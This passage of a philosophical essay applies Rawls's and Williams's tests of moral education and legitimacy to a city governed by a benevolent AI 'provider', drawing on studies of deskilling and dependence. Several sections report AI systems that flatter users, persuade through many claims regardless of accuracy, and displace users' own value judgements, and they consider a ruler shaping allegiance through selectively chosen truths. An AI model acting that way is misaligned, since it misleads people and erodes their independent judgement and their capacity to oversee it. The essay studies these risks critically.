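Experiments last weeks, whereas most subjects would live under the provider from birth. In *On the Endogeneity of Political Preferences* (2015), Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln and Matthias Schündeln studied about 380,000 survey responses from 104 countries, collected from 1994 to 2013. They compared people in the same country and year who had spent different lengths of time under democracy, and found that support for democracy grew with experience of it. About eight and a half more years of democracy made as much difference as having a secondary rather than a primary education. In *Communism's Shadow* (2017), Grigore Pop-Eleches and Joshua Tucker found that people who had lived longer under communist rule tended to support democracy less and to want the state to take more responsibility for people's welfare.

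People seem to acquire some of their political values from the system they live under, so subjects of the provider would probably care more about fair provision and less about the vote than people in a democracy do. But the surveys measure support for democracy, which is different from a sense of justice. Someone may favour elections because their country grew rich after introducing them, and someone else may want the state to support the unemployed out of a concern for fairness. The studies are better evidence of which conception of justice people are likely to hold than of whether they hold one at all.

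Dissidents show that people can acquire a demanding sense of justice under an unaccountable government. In 1977, a group of Czechoslovak citizens published Charter 77, which called on the government to respect the human-rights covenants it had ratified. They applied public standards to the authorities, as Rawls expects of people who have mastered principles of justice. Fewer than 2,000 people signed over the next twelve years, but signers could lose their jobs, so we can't tell how many agreed. In Poland, the trade union Solidarity gained around ten million members within about a year of its founding in 1980, and its younger members had known only communist government.

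Like Frederick Douglass's life, these cases refute the claim that nobody can develop a sense of justice without political power. They are weaker evidence against the claim that people need practice, because the dissidents got plenty of it by creating the opportunities to govern that Communist rule had denied them. Solidarity's members elected delegates, argued over a programme and negotiated with the government.

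The communist states are a poor guide to the city in other ways too. They imprisoned critics, so people learned to hide their opinions and distrust their neighbours, which can affect how they answer surveys years later. They also made people vote in elections with a single list of candidates, which may have taught them that politics is a sham. The provider does none of this, so trust and honest argument should survive better in the city. But harsh rule also gives people something to resist. A Polish worker in 1980 could see what was wrong from the price of meat, while a subject of the provider has an income and a good clinic, and so no obvious reason to study the constitution. The history of harsh regimes might therefore make us too pessimistic about subjects' trust in one another and too optimistic about their interest in politics.

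British Hong Kong is a closer comparison. London appointed a governor whom residents could not remove, and voters could not directly elect any legislators until 1991. But by the later decades of British rule, residents had respected courts, a lively press and rapidly growing incomes. Many people who grew up there did not become politically passive. In 2003, six years after the handover to China, about half a million people marched against a proposed security law, and in 2014 protesters occupied streets for more than two months to demand a freer choice of candidates for city leader. The comparison isn't exact, since the governor answered to an elected government in London and residents could see how other democracies worked. Many of the 2014 protesters were also too young to remember British rule. Still, the case suggests that free speech and fair courts can sustain a desire for political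 rights that people have never fully had.

### When an AI system does the work

The founders of the city may arrive with political skills and then lose them. The philosopher Shannon Vallor described this risk in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). She argued that people acquire moral skills like other skills, by practising in varied situations and finding out how well they did. Someone who looks after an ageing parent learns to notice pain that the parent hides, and to help without humiliating him. If a robot takes over the care, she may never learn this. Vallor thought such losses were avoidable, since technology can also give people more opportunities to practise. She also distinguished skill from virtue, because a person can use her understanding of others to hurt them.

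If Vallor is right, people under AI rule might be unable to act on their sense of justice even if they still wanted to. A subject might want the losses from the drought to be shared fairly and still not know how to compare a farmer's lost crop with a pensioner's lost income.

Studies of other skills suggest that people can lose them fairly quickly. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), examined four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without the system, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as which patients the doctors examined without AI.

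In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to work with an unfamiliar software library, and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. In a test afterwards without the assistant, those who had used it averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. Among the assistant's users, those who asked it to explain ideas tended to learn more than those who had it write the code. This favours the consulting provider over the silent one, as long as its subjects try to solve some problems themselves before they read its answer.

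Weighing competing claims is a different skill from finding growths or writing code. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to it in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one experiment, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot flattered them became more convinced that they were right, and less willing to make amends, than those whose chatbot did not. They also rated its answers more highly. A benevolent provider would presumably avoid flattery, but one that judged itself by its subjects' contentment might drift into it. The harm in this experiment came from what the chatbot told people, not from a lack of practice, so it is different from the harm Vallor feared.

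### How little power most voters have

A defender of the city can object that ordinary citizens of democracies get hardly any practice either. In an election with a million voters, a single vote almost never changes the result. Mill conceded in a review of Tocqueville that a political act people perform only once every few years hardly changes their minds or morals. Rawls expects that even in a well-governed state only a small fraction of people may devote much time to politics. He adds that people with less money withdraw into apathy and resentment where wealthy interests dominate public debate. If the provider abolished elections, a typical voter might lose only a few minutes of practice every four years.

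Rawls can reply that a citizen learns from forming and defending his opinion, however small his chance of deciding the election. But if that were enough, people would learn just as much from advisory votes that the provider encouraged them to argue about and was free to ignore. So Rawls has to add that people learn this way only if they believe their votes together will settle something. The Brown experiment gives this limited support, since everyone there voted and supporters of the fine cooperated more when the computer counted the votes.

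The loss to the city is also greater than the loss to a typical voter. Suppose a democratic city of a million people has 60 councillors, 500 school governors and 5,000 active members of political parties, or about one person in 180. The councillors and governors have to make decisions that some people resent, and then face those people at the next meeting. Other citizens learn from them by reading about their disputes or hearing about them from a relative on the council. The silent city has nobody like this. If its provider disappeared, it might have no one who knew how to pass a budget, whereas a democratic city of the same size would have several thousand people with some idea of how to do it.

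The objection therefore defeats Mill's broadest claims about what voting does for each person, but not the view that a society needs many people with experience of public decisions. Rawls adds that these people should come more or less equally from every part of society. Real democracies often fall short of this, and a provider that trained subjects from every district might come closer.

### Practice without political power

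Perhaps people under AI rule could practise governing themselves in smaller associations. Members of a housing cooperative who must decide whether a home goes to a man in a wheelchair or to a family that has waited longer are already applying principles of justice. They have to give reasons to people who will lose by the decision and who will still be their neighbours afterwards. Pateman took this possibility seriously for whole firms, and devoted a chapter to the workers' councils of Yugoslavia, which operated under a one-party state.

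The provider could also let juries of subjects decide disputes and criminal cases, and bind itself to leave their verdicts alone. The jurors would make decisions with real consequences, even though they would have no power over the provider. Mill thought that jury service taught ordinary Englishmen to weigh interests other than their own, though he considered it a lesser education than Athenian citizens got from their courts and assembly. John Gastil and colleagues found some support for Mill in *The Jury and Democracy* (2010). Americans who had seldom voted tended to vote more often after deliberating on a criminal jury.

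A simulation could offer more cases and more variety. The provider might give a thousand subjects last year's figures, ask them to draw up a budget, and show them what would probably have happened to each district. Pilots learn to handle engine failures in simulators, and people could presumably learn something about fair taxation in a similar way. But pilots go on to fly real aeroplanes, while someone who has only closed clinics in a simulation has never had to explain a closure to a patient who depended on one, and may take the exercise less seriously for that reason. If the provider judges the budgets, ambitious subjects will also learn to guess what it would have done, and they could become very good at this without forming any opinion about whether it was fair. Subjects would learn more if they judged one another's budgets, and more still if the provider gave each district some money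 to spend as it chose.

Practice of these kinds could replace much of what people learn from politics, and local budgets and binding juries could replace more of it than simulations could. Subjects would learn to compare claims, hear both sides and live with an unpopular decision. They would not get the same practice in judging the provider. The city's juries never hear a case against the provider, and the cooperative can't decide whether the provider may overrule it. Subjects in the consulting city can criticise the provider's reasons, but they never have to decide whether to stop the provider. That decision takes different skills, such as telling an unjust order from one whose reasons they don't yet understand, and agreeing with thousands of strangers on when to refuse. If the provider told its engineers to divert the river, they would have to attempt this for the first time.

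## Whether the subjects' allegiance would be their own

Suppose the engineers refuse to divert the river because it would be unjust to the farming town. They may have learned their idea of justice in schools the provider runs, from books it wrote. Their refusal might then show only that the training worked, and so might their contentment the rest of the year. But nearly everyone learns morality from somebody with power over them, so that alone can't make a person's sense of justice any less her own.

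### Rawls's test

Rawls starts from a doubt people sometimes have about their own consciences. A woman who feels guilty whenever she contradicts an official may trace the feeling to a childhood of submitting to authority, and wonder why she should keep heeding it. Rawls agrees that if family history and class completely explain her scruples, and she has no other reason to heed them, they shouldn't govern her life. But he thinks that in a well-ordered society she would have many other reasons. She could learn the whole history of how she acquired her sense of justice and still endorse it, because she would find that her teachers had followed principles she would herself have chosen in the original position.

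Teachers must therefore give as many reasons as their pupils can follow, and they mustn't take unfair advantage of human weakness. Early lessons should point ahead to the principles that pupils will later use to judge those lessons. Eventually a pupil can defend her conception of justice on grounds she sets out for herself, without relying on tradition or other people's opinions. Rawls contrasts a sense of justice formed this way with a psychological mechanism "cleverly installed by those in authority" to make people comply with rules that serve the authorities' interests.

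A defender of the city may point to the word "interests", since a benevolent provider's rules serve its subjects and an AI system may have no interests of its own to advance. But Rawls also says that moral education must not be simply a causal sequence that ends in the right feelings. Even if the provider meant well and the subjects were delighted when they found out, a drug in the water supply that made everyone fair-minded would break this condition, because it would give them no reasons to be fair.

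In *John Rawls: Between Two Enlightenments*, Michael Frazer describes two eighteenth-century accounts of what it means to endorse one's education, and thinks Rawls owes something to both. For Kant, a standard is a person's own if her reason approves it, and feelings she picked up elsewhere are acceptable as long as they conform to reason. For David Hume, the whole mind, including feelings and imagination, examines itself and keeps the sentiments it can still approve of after repeated scrutiny. A subject might care about fair treatment because of stories she heard at school. On Kant's view, she need only be able to justify fair treatment by argument, but on Hume's she must also be able to learn why the provider chose those stories without rejecting what they taught her.

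On either view, she examines her education with a mind that it formed. A provider skilled enough to shape her feelings about justice could presumably also shape how she feels about that influence. Rawls has a partial answer, because he also asks whether free and equal people would choose her principles behind the veil of ignorance, and her schooling cannot change whether they would. She still has to work this out using the judgement she has, but she can do so with other people and compare her conclusion with those of philosophers who died before the provider existed.

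### Useful falsehoods and selected truths

Rawls rules out two ways of securing allegiance. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates proposes to tell the citizens that they were all born from the earth, and that a god mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into their auxiliaries, and iron or bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. People who believed this Noble Lie would accept their places and care for one another as siblings. In Fyodor Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), a Grand Inquisitor in Seville tells Christ, who has returned to earth, that most people can't bear freedom and are happier when the Church takes it from them. The Inquisitor no longer believes in the religion he uses to rule them. Both schemes are defended as good for the people, but they depend on people not knowing how their society works, so they fail Rawls's requirement of public knowledge.

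Plato hoped that the rulers might come to believe the myth too. They would then be sincere, but the citizens would still owe their contentment to a falsehood. The provider therefore has to be sincere, and what it teaches has to be true. An AI system can sincerely teach something false, if the word "sincere" applies to AI systems.

Even if the provider were both honest and right, it could still mislead its pupils by choosing what to tell them. A history course containing only true statements might cover the Athenian assembly's vote to invade Sicily, which ended in disaster, and the elections that helped bring Hitler to power, but leave out every case in which voters peacefully removed a bad government. A former pupil who discovered the omission would have good reason to reconsider her view of voting. To pass Rawls's test, an honest provider would have to be open about how it selects its material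 and willing to teach the best arguments against its own rule. Its critics should write that lesson, because a teacher who presents only weak objections can leave pupils more confident than if they had heard none.

### Williams's principle

In essays collected as *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), the British philosopher Bernard Williams defended a more sceptical test, which he called the *critical theory principle*. People's acceptance of a justification for power doesn't count in its favour if that power produced the acceptance. Otherwise any ruler could become legitimate through good enough propaganda. The principle removes one piece of evidence for such a ruler's legitimacy, so the ruler's defenders must find others, but it doesn't show that the ruler is illegitimate.

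The provider can be honest and still fail this principle. Suppose its schools truthfully teach that it governs better than any elected council would, and nearly all its subjects grow up agreeing that it should rule. Their agreement is little evidence that it should, because schools under a worse provider could have produced the same agreement.

Williams conceded that it is hard to say when power has "produced" an acceptance in the relevant sense. A man may support the provider because its clinic saved his mother. The provider built the clinic, so in one sense its power produced his support, but if that were enough to disqualify his support, no government could earn anyone's support by governing well. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams suggested asking whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it. The man would probably go on supporting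 the provider, because the clinic really did save his mother. Someone who supports the provider because of a pledge he recited every morning from the age of five might stop.

Read this way, Williams's principle is close to Rawls's test, but Rawls asks about a person's moral feelings in general, while Williams asks only about her acceptance of somebody's power. The nurse believes that clinics should treat the sickest patients first. If a school run by the provider taught her this and gave her reasons, she can explain it herself, and it does nothing to support the provider's claim to rule. She could even use it against the provider. Her colleague was taught at the same school that only the provider is fit to govern the city. He may be able to recite the arguments, but this belief keeps his teacher in power, so he has to ask whether he would hold it if someone else had taught him. The subjects'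 sense of justice could therefore be their own even if their acceptance of the provider was not.

### When nobody else can check

Suppose the consulting provider publishes every lesson it has ever given, with its reasons for giving it. The nurse spends a winter reading this archive and concludes that her education was fair. In a second city, a dishonest provider publishes an identical archive by leaving out the unfair lessons it gave, and a nurse there reads it and reaches the same conclusion. The second nurse is wrong, but she has the same evidence as the first, so if neither can check the archive against anything else, the first is right only by luck.

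This matters for Rawls because he wants people to *know* that their institutions are just. A defender can say that people take most of what they learn on trust, as a schoolgirl in Lyon does when she learns about the French Revolution. But she can rely on what she is taught partly because lying about it is risky. Historians in other countries have other archives and sometimes a strong wish to embarrass French historians, and they are free to check the account and publish what they find.

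The city's subjects have some of this protection. They can speak freely, so they can keep old textbooks, interview retired teachers and print what they find. That would expose a false textbook quite quickly. It would work less well if an AI tutor taught each child separately, adjusting every explanation to what that child found convincing. Each child might then receive a different course, and nobody but the provider would have seen more than a few of them. Parents could pool their children's lessons, but to compare them they would need software that the provider didn't control.

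An honest provider can safely allow such checks and should welcome them, because without them its subjects can't tell it from a clever liar. It could leave the schools to parents, churches and cooperatives, or at least teach from common textbooks. All this would still depend on its permission, but Rawls's test concerns how people acquired their sense of justice. If several independent schools taught them, the provider's power to close those schools doesn't change how they learned.

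### A true belief that nothing can change

Rawls considers the objection that a society can secure people's self-respect without equal liberty. In a feudal or caste society, people believe that everyone has an allotted place in the natural order. They compare themselves only with others of their own rank, and if it ever occurs to them to question their position, they resign themselves to it. Rawls observes that the question of social justice never comes up among people who think this way, because they believe nobody can alter the social order and so see no need for principles to judge it.

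He replies that the belief is false, because institutions change and people take part in changing them. Since the parties in the original position base their choice on true general beliefs, a well-ordered society can't keep its members quiet by teaching them that the social order is fixed. He thinks that once people abandon this belief, they tend to move towards equal liberty.

In the city, a similar belief would be true, because the form of government isn't a subject's to change. Rawls can't accuse a subject who believes this of an error, and a provider that told her so would be telling the truth. If accepting one's place is objectionable only when it rests on a mistake, the objection doesn't apply to the city.

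But the caste member thinks that nobody on earth can change the order, while the subject knows that the provider could, for instance by holding an election next spring. The provider makes her belief true by refusing every year to do so, and it can't then cite the belief's truth as a reason for her to be content. A jailer can truthfully tell a prisoner that the door won't open, but that has no bearing on whether the jailer ought to unlock it. The question of justice therefore remains, and the provider could act on the answer.

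How true the belief is also depends on who the provider is. A ruling family needs people to guard its buildings and maintain its machines, and it would have to negotiate if enough of them stopped work. Its subjects may have more power than they think, and a family that encouraged them to feel powerless would be close to telling a Noble Lie. A strike might give subjects no leverage over an AI system that could run the city without human help. In the temporary city, subjects can't change the government now but expect to later, which gives them a practical reason to keep judging it.

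A true belief that institutions can't change can have the same psychological effect that Rawls fears from a false one. He expects people to demand equal liberty once they see that institutions can change, so people who rightly see no prospect of change may never demand it. They may also persuade themselves that what they can't change is fair. If so, dependence alone would produce acceptance, without the provider having to teach anybody anything.

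### Whether dependence makes rulers look legitimate

*System justification theory*, which the psychologist John Jost developed with several colleagues, predicts something of this kind. It holds that people want to see their society as fair, and that the people with the strongest motive to do so are often those who depend on it most. Jojanneke van der Toorn's *The legitimation of inequality* describes five studies that she published with Tom Tyler and Jost in 2011. Three of them examined real authorities in education, politics and law. People who depended more on an authority trusted it more and were readier to defer to it, even after accounting for how fair its procedures were and how favorable its decisions were to them. One of the authorities was dealing with a water shortage in California, much like the drought in the city.

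Those three studies could show only a correlation. In two further experiments, the researchers made some people highly dependent on an authority and others less dependent. The highly dependent people saw the authority as more legitimate and agreed to more of its additional requests. They also judged their own outcomes to be better, although both groups had received the same outcomes. This is worrying for the city, because its subjects might misjudge even the benefits that they think justify the provider's rule.

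Leiden University's *Disadvantage and the Legitimation of the System and its Representatives* summarises later work by the same group that extended the finding. In a representative sample of American workers, those who depended more on their jobs financially saw their supervisors as more legitimate. People also defended the social system more when the researchers prompted them to feel powerless, even after they read explanations of race, class and gender gaps that challenged the system.

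Other researchers have found the opposite. Mazepus and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Fairness matters when responding to disasters*, asked 2,677 students in the Netherlands, France, Poland, Ukraine and Russia to imagine a flood in their region. Each student read one of 16 versions of the story, which varied four features of the situation and the government's response, and rated the government's legitimacy from 1 to 7.

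| Feature of the story | Average rating without it | Average rating with it |
|---|---|---|
| The student's family has lost essentials and depends on aid | 3.97 | 3.74 |
| The student receives aid | 3.63 | 4.08 |
| Officials listen to the victims before deciding | 3.55 | 4.17 |
| Everyone in need receives aid | 3.41 | 4.31 |

Dependence slightly *lowered* the government's legitimacy in stories where the student got no aid, and made no difference in the others. Mazepus and van Leeuwen also cite Mark Brandt's 2013 analysis of large surveys, in which people with low incomes or little education did not trust authorities more than others did. They suspect that the effect either doesn't exist or is peculiar to North America.

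Neither body of evidence involves a life spent under one provider. The students only imagined their flood, and the less dependent ones imagined losing a car, which some may have expected an insurer to replace. An hour-long experiment can't create real dependence either. Still, the flood study offers the provider's defenders some support. If fair distribution and a hearing do more than dependence to make a government look legitimate, the consulting provider could earn much of its support in a way that subjects would still approve of once they understood it. But they would need an accurate idea of how fairly it was treating everyone, and most of what they knew about that might come from conversations with the provider.

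### How persuasive the provider could be

AI systems can already persuade people more effectively than very good human debaters can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations in all. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The strongest humans were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had helped choose the topics and spent about eight hours researching them. They moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further. Across the policy experiments, 48 per cent of those who began as opponents of a policy supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with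 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they wrote. They answered almost instantly with about 294 words at a time, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims persuaded people more, and inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. People were also very bad at noticing inaccuracy. Whether they felt their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

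An honest provider would make only accurate claims, but its subjects apparently couldn't tell from talking to it that it was honest. They might lose arguments with it even when they were right. If residents objected to the closure of a tram line, the provider could answer each of them at once with thirty-odd facts, and many would go home convinced before anyone had looked up any of them. It could limit its replies to fifty words and wait a minute and a half before sending them, which would be a real concession, but it would still argue about as well as a coached debate champion.

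When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable, so a ruler couldn't secure lifelong allegiance with one conversation. But the provider could talk to its subjects every day, and the experiments don't show whether repeated persuasion adds up. They also measured opinions about particular policies, which people probably change more easily than their views on who should rule. And the participants were paid volunteers who had nothing to fear or hope for from the system.

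### People who hand over their judgement

People sometimes give an AI system authority over them even when it hasn't tried to persuade them to. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with the AI assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers used language models to look for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really theirs, or act against their values.

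Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Milder cases were most common in conversations about personal matters, and about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind. A smaller group of users treated Claude as their superior. They called it "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions, and told it that it knew better than they did. Claude had no power over these users, and they could have ended the conversation at any time.

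Sharma and colleagues regard deference as harmful when it leaves people with beliefs, judgements or actions that aren't true to the world or to themselves. It can also be reasonable, as when children defer to parents or patients to doctors. By their standard, a subject who defers to an accurate provider about groundwater loses nothing. They worry more about values, and argue that an AI system that substitutes its own value judgements for a person's risks disempowering her, however good its intentions.

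Some users later regretted what they had done on Claude's advice. People who had sent messages that it wrote for them said things like "it wasn't me". In effect, they could not endorse their actions once they saw where those actions came from, which is the reaction Rawls's test is meant to bring out. The researchers found no clear sign of anyone realising that they had adopted Claude's *values*, but they warn that some people may have done so without realising it. Someone who has fully adopted another's values has no other values by which to regret it, so the test may miss the subjects whose allegiance is least their own.

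Users' approval is no better a guide. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk. These findings cover only one product, and Claude itself did much of the classifying, although its ratings were usually close to those of human reviewers. A benevolent provider still has reason not to treat its subjects' satisfaction as proof that they think for themselves.

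### Parents and democratic schools

A defender of the city can reply that, by this standard, no one's allegiance is their own. Parents choose a child's first language and religion. Democratic governments run schools with flags, anthems and flattering histories, and they too benefit when pupils grow up loyal. If acceptance doesn't count when power has produced it, much of the support for existing democracies doesn't count either.

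Much of this reply is right. Williams's principle also applies to elected governments, and a citizen who supports democracy only because of a morning ritual at school is in no better position than the provider's pupil. Upbringing influences people under any government, so the difference between the city and a democracy lies in what happens when that influence goes wrong and who can correct it.

In 1940 the United States Supreme Court allowed public schools to expel children who refused to salute the flag. Some families of Jehovah's Witnesses, who regarded the salute as idolatry, kept refusing. In 1943, in a case from West Virginia, the Court reversed itself and held that no official may prescribe what people must believe in politics or religion. A small and unpopular minority was able to stop the state's attempt to manufacture allegiance, but no court in the city could hear such a case against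 the provider.

Democratic pupils also grow up to vote on what schools teach, so they can eventually change the curriculum they went through, whereas subjects in the silent and consulting cities can only ask for changes. Parents have great power over small children, but good parents aim to make themselves unnecessary, and they usually have to compete with grandparents, teachers and other children's families. A grown-up daughter can reject her father's politics without his consent, and she will often have met somebody who argued against them.

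These differences are matters of degree. A child in a remote village, whose parents, priest and teacher all agree, may hear fewer points of view than a child in a city where the provider leaves education to a dozen rival associations. Subjects educated in this second way could develop a sense of justice that was as much their own as most people's is. The provider would have more trouble showing that they freely accepted its rule, because they would form their opinion of it while depending on it for their income, safety and much of their information.

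One advantage of the temporary provider is that its former subjects could judge their education after the provider had stopped governing them. They could open the archive and question the system that had taught them. From January 1992, Germans could read the files the East German secret police had kept on them, and some learned that friends or relatives had been informers. They could do so only because the state that had compiled the files no longer existed.

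## The congruence argument, and whether justice would be part of the subjects' good

A subject might study her whole education, find nothing wrong with it, and still wonder whether her sense of justice is good for her. Daniel, for example, is a clerk who keeps the waiting list for the city's public flats. He thinks flats should go to the people who need them most. His brother, who is ninth on the list, has asked him to alter a date, and nobody would notice. Daniel wants to do the fair thing, but he has already lost money and sleep by being fair, and he wonders whether his life would be better if he cared less about fairness.

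Rawls takes up this question at the end of *A Theory of Justice*. He tries to show that being governed by one's sense of justice is part of one's own good, a match he calls *congruence*. If this isn't true for many people, he expects their society to rely more on punishment and to be less stable.

### What Rawls has to show

For Rawls, a person's good is successfully carrying out a rational plan of life, the plan she would choose if she knew the relevant facts and had thought carefully about the consequences. His *thin theory* of the good adds general facts about human wants and abilities but no principles of justice, because including them would assume what he wants to prove.

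It would be too easy to answer Daniel by saying that he already wants above all to be just, and so gets what he most wants by acting justly. Rawls calls the question trivial in this form. He therefore imagines someone who gives his sense of justice only as much weight as he gives to the other things he can have by being just. Rawls then asks whether those things are worth what this person must give up to be just.

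Rawls's argument is meant for someone like Daniel, who already has a sense of justice and is deciding whether to keep it. It isn't meant to convert an egoist, who cares only about his own wealth, pleasure and standing. Daniel can't decide case by case, because someone who stays ready to cheat whenever the gain is large enough has already stopped being just. He has to choose between two ways of living for years to come.

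Rawls also assumes that Daniel's institutions are just, that other people have a sense of justice and will keep it, and that Daniel knows all this. In the city, the other subjects may well have a sense of justice, but the institutions deny everybody the vote. Rawls gives four grounds for congruence, and some depend on just institutions much more than others.

### Pretending to be just, and caring for other people

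If Daniel gave up his sense of justice, he would have to hide the fact. Everyone around him accepts the same principles and expects him to accept them too, so he would spend his life professing views he didn't hold. Rawls counts only the strain of taking precautions and the loss of spontaneity, not the wrongness of deception. He admits that in most actual societies the strain may be slight, because unjust institutions and other people's shabby behaviour make one's own deceits easier to bear.

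Daniel's colleagues are fair, so he would be uncomfortable cheating in front of them. But nobody ever asked him to agree to the rules, which gives him an excuse that a citizen of a well-ordered society would lack. The provider's inspectors might make cheating harder to hide, but that would only give him a reason to fear being caught, whereas Rawls's point is about what it is like to live a double life among people one respects.

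The next ground is affection. Rawls thinks that wanting to be fair to friends is as much a part of friendship as missing them when they are away. Daniel might therefore decide to be just to his friends and to nobody else. Rawls replies that in a well-ordered society people's attachments spread widely, and that a cheat usually can't choose his victims. Someone who evades his taxes takes a little from everyone, including his friends, and secretly passing part of the gain back to them would be complicated.

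This ground depends least on accountability, because people can love their neighbours under any government. But it would be weaker in the city than in Rawls's society, where citizens pay for their institutions and cheating can therefore cost one's friends money. If Daniel claims the guaranteed income twice and the provider makes up the money from its own factories, none of his friends loses anything. A rich enough provider could absorb most of the losses that cheating causes, so caring about their friends would give people less reason to be honest. It would still give them a reason not to cheat over things that even a rich provider can't multiply, such as flats overlooking the harbour, and it would give them more reason to be honest during a drought.

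Affection doesn't settle Daniel's own case in any society. He can see the names on his list, so he could put his brother ahead of eight people he has never met.

### Taking part in a just society

Rawls's third ground starts from the *Aristotelian Principle*, the claim that, other things being equal, people enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more as the abilities develop or the activity becomes more complex. Someone who can play both chess and draughts will generally prefer chess. Rawls pictures chains of activities, each using all the skills of the one before it and some further ones. People tend to move up the chains they have started on until the effort of further practice outweighs the extra enjoyment. He adds a *companion effect*: we also enjoy watching others do something well, and it makes us want to do the same.

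Rawls supports the Aristotelian Principle with everyday observation and a suggestion about natural selection, which is weak evidence for a premise on which so much of his argument depends. He also presents it as a tendency with exceptions, and accepts that if a man's only pleasure is counting the blades of grass in park squares, then counting grass is his good.

Nobody has time to develop all their abilities, so people depend on one another to develop the rest. Rawls imagines an orchestra whose members could each have learned any of the instruments equally well. Each takes up one instrument, and together they realise abilities that all of them have. He calls such a group a *social union*, because its members share a final end and value their common activity for its own sake. Wanting the same thing isn't enough to form a social union, since Grant and Lee, opposing generals in the American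 Civil War, both wanted to hold the city of Richmond. The players in a good match all want a fair and well-played game, which they can have only by producing it together.

The opposite of a social union is a *private society*, whose members treat institutions only as a means to their own ends, as drivers treat a road. Such a society might happen to divide its wealth fairly, but it would normally need sanctions to keep doing so.

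Rawls describes a well-ordered society as a "social union of social unions". Its families, choirs and firms each have their own aims, and everyone also shares in the further activity of keeping the society's institutions just. This is the most complex activity of all, so if the Aristotelian Principle is true, people should enjoy it. They can share in it fully only if they accept the principles that govern it. If Daniel gave up his sense of justice, he would still live among these people but could no longer see their achievement as his own.

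The city has plenty of small social unions, such as choirs. Whether the city as a whole is one depends on whether the subjects carry out its institutions together or only use them. Someone who thinks it is one can argue that footballers don't write the laws of football. Likewise, Daniel, his colleagues and the applicants who describe their needs honestly are all following fair rules that somebody else made, and the fair result is their achievement. This reply shows that people can form a social union without having written its rules.

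But the Aristotelian Principle also predicts that they will want to go further. After ten years of applying the rule for flats, Daniel will probably have ideas about a better rule. The next step up the chain would be a seat on the body that decides, but the provider has reserved that step for itself. He could take up the violin instead, since the principle doesn't favour any particular chain. Freeman (2003), in *Congruence and the Good of Justice*, raises the same difficulty for Rawls's own society. The principle alone can't explain why everyone should develop a sense of justice rather than some other complex ability, or why it should govern all the others.

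The defender might add that the provider is the city's specialist in government. Rawls welcomes specialisation, since he thinks that even in a fully just society people rely on others to do things they might have done themselves. Subjects could perhaps see a ruling family this way, but they could hardly see an AI system this way, because they couldn't have developed its abilities themselves. A superior machine needn't spoil an activity. Computers have been stronger than the best human chess players for decades, and people still love the game. But chess players still play one another, whereas the provider governs *in place of* its subjects. To preserve the enjoyment Rawls describes, it would have to leave them some public decisions of their own.

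### Expressing one's nature

Each ground so far leaves Daniel room to compromise. If he cheated a stranger once every ten years, he would keep nearly all his ease, his friendships and his share in the common life. Rawls concedes that such things come in degrees, and he relies on a ground taken from Kant to rule the compromise out. Its steps are as follows:

1. People in a well-ordered society want to express their nature as free and equal rational beings.
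2. They express it by acting on the principles that such beings would choose for themselves, which are the principles that the parties choose in the original position.
3. A sense of justice is a desire to act on those same principles, so in practice it is the same desire.
4. Those principles take priority over all other aims, so a person who weighs them against a holiday isn't really acting on them.
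5. People can therefore express their nature only by keeping their sense of justice in command.

In the city, this argument fails at the third step for some subjects and has an unwelcome conclusion for the rest. The nurse who treats the sickest first has never thought about the vote, so her principles leave out equal political liberty. On Rawls's account, acting on them all her life would not fully express her nature.

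Suppose a friend of hers does hold Rawls's principles. All five steps are true of the friend, even though she has no vote, because a person can act on principles of justice under any government. But under those principles she ought to have a vote, so acting on them includes pressing the provider for one. The Kantian ground gives her a reason to keep her sense of justice, but not to support the provider's permanent rule. She could fully support only the temporary provider, and only if she believed its rule would end on the set date and thought the delay necessary.

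The table gives the premise on which each ground depends and how it fares in each version of the city.

| Ground | What has to be true | Silent | Consulting | Temporary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strain of pretending | Subjects profess shared principles to one another | Weak: they can follow instructions without professing anything | Holds if they discuss and accept the published principles | Holds, and more firmly as they run the institutions |
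| Care for others | Injustice hurts people they care about | Holds for scarce goods, fails where the provider makes up the loss | The same | Stronger once they pay for the institutions themselves |
| Shared public life | They carry out just institutions together | Fails beyond clubs, workplaces and everyday rule-keeping | Partly true: they can improve a rule but never decide on it | Increasingly true during training |
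| Expressing one's nature | Their principles are those that free and equal people would choose | True only of subjects who object to the provider's position | The same | Can hold if they accept the delay as a route to equal liberty |

### Whether the reasons outweigh the cost

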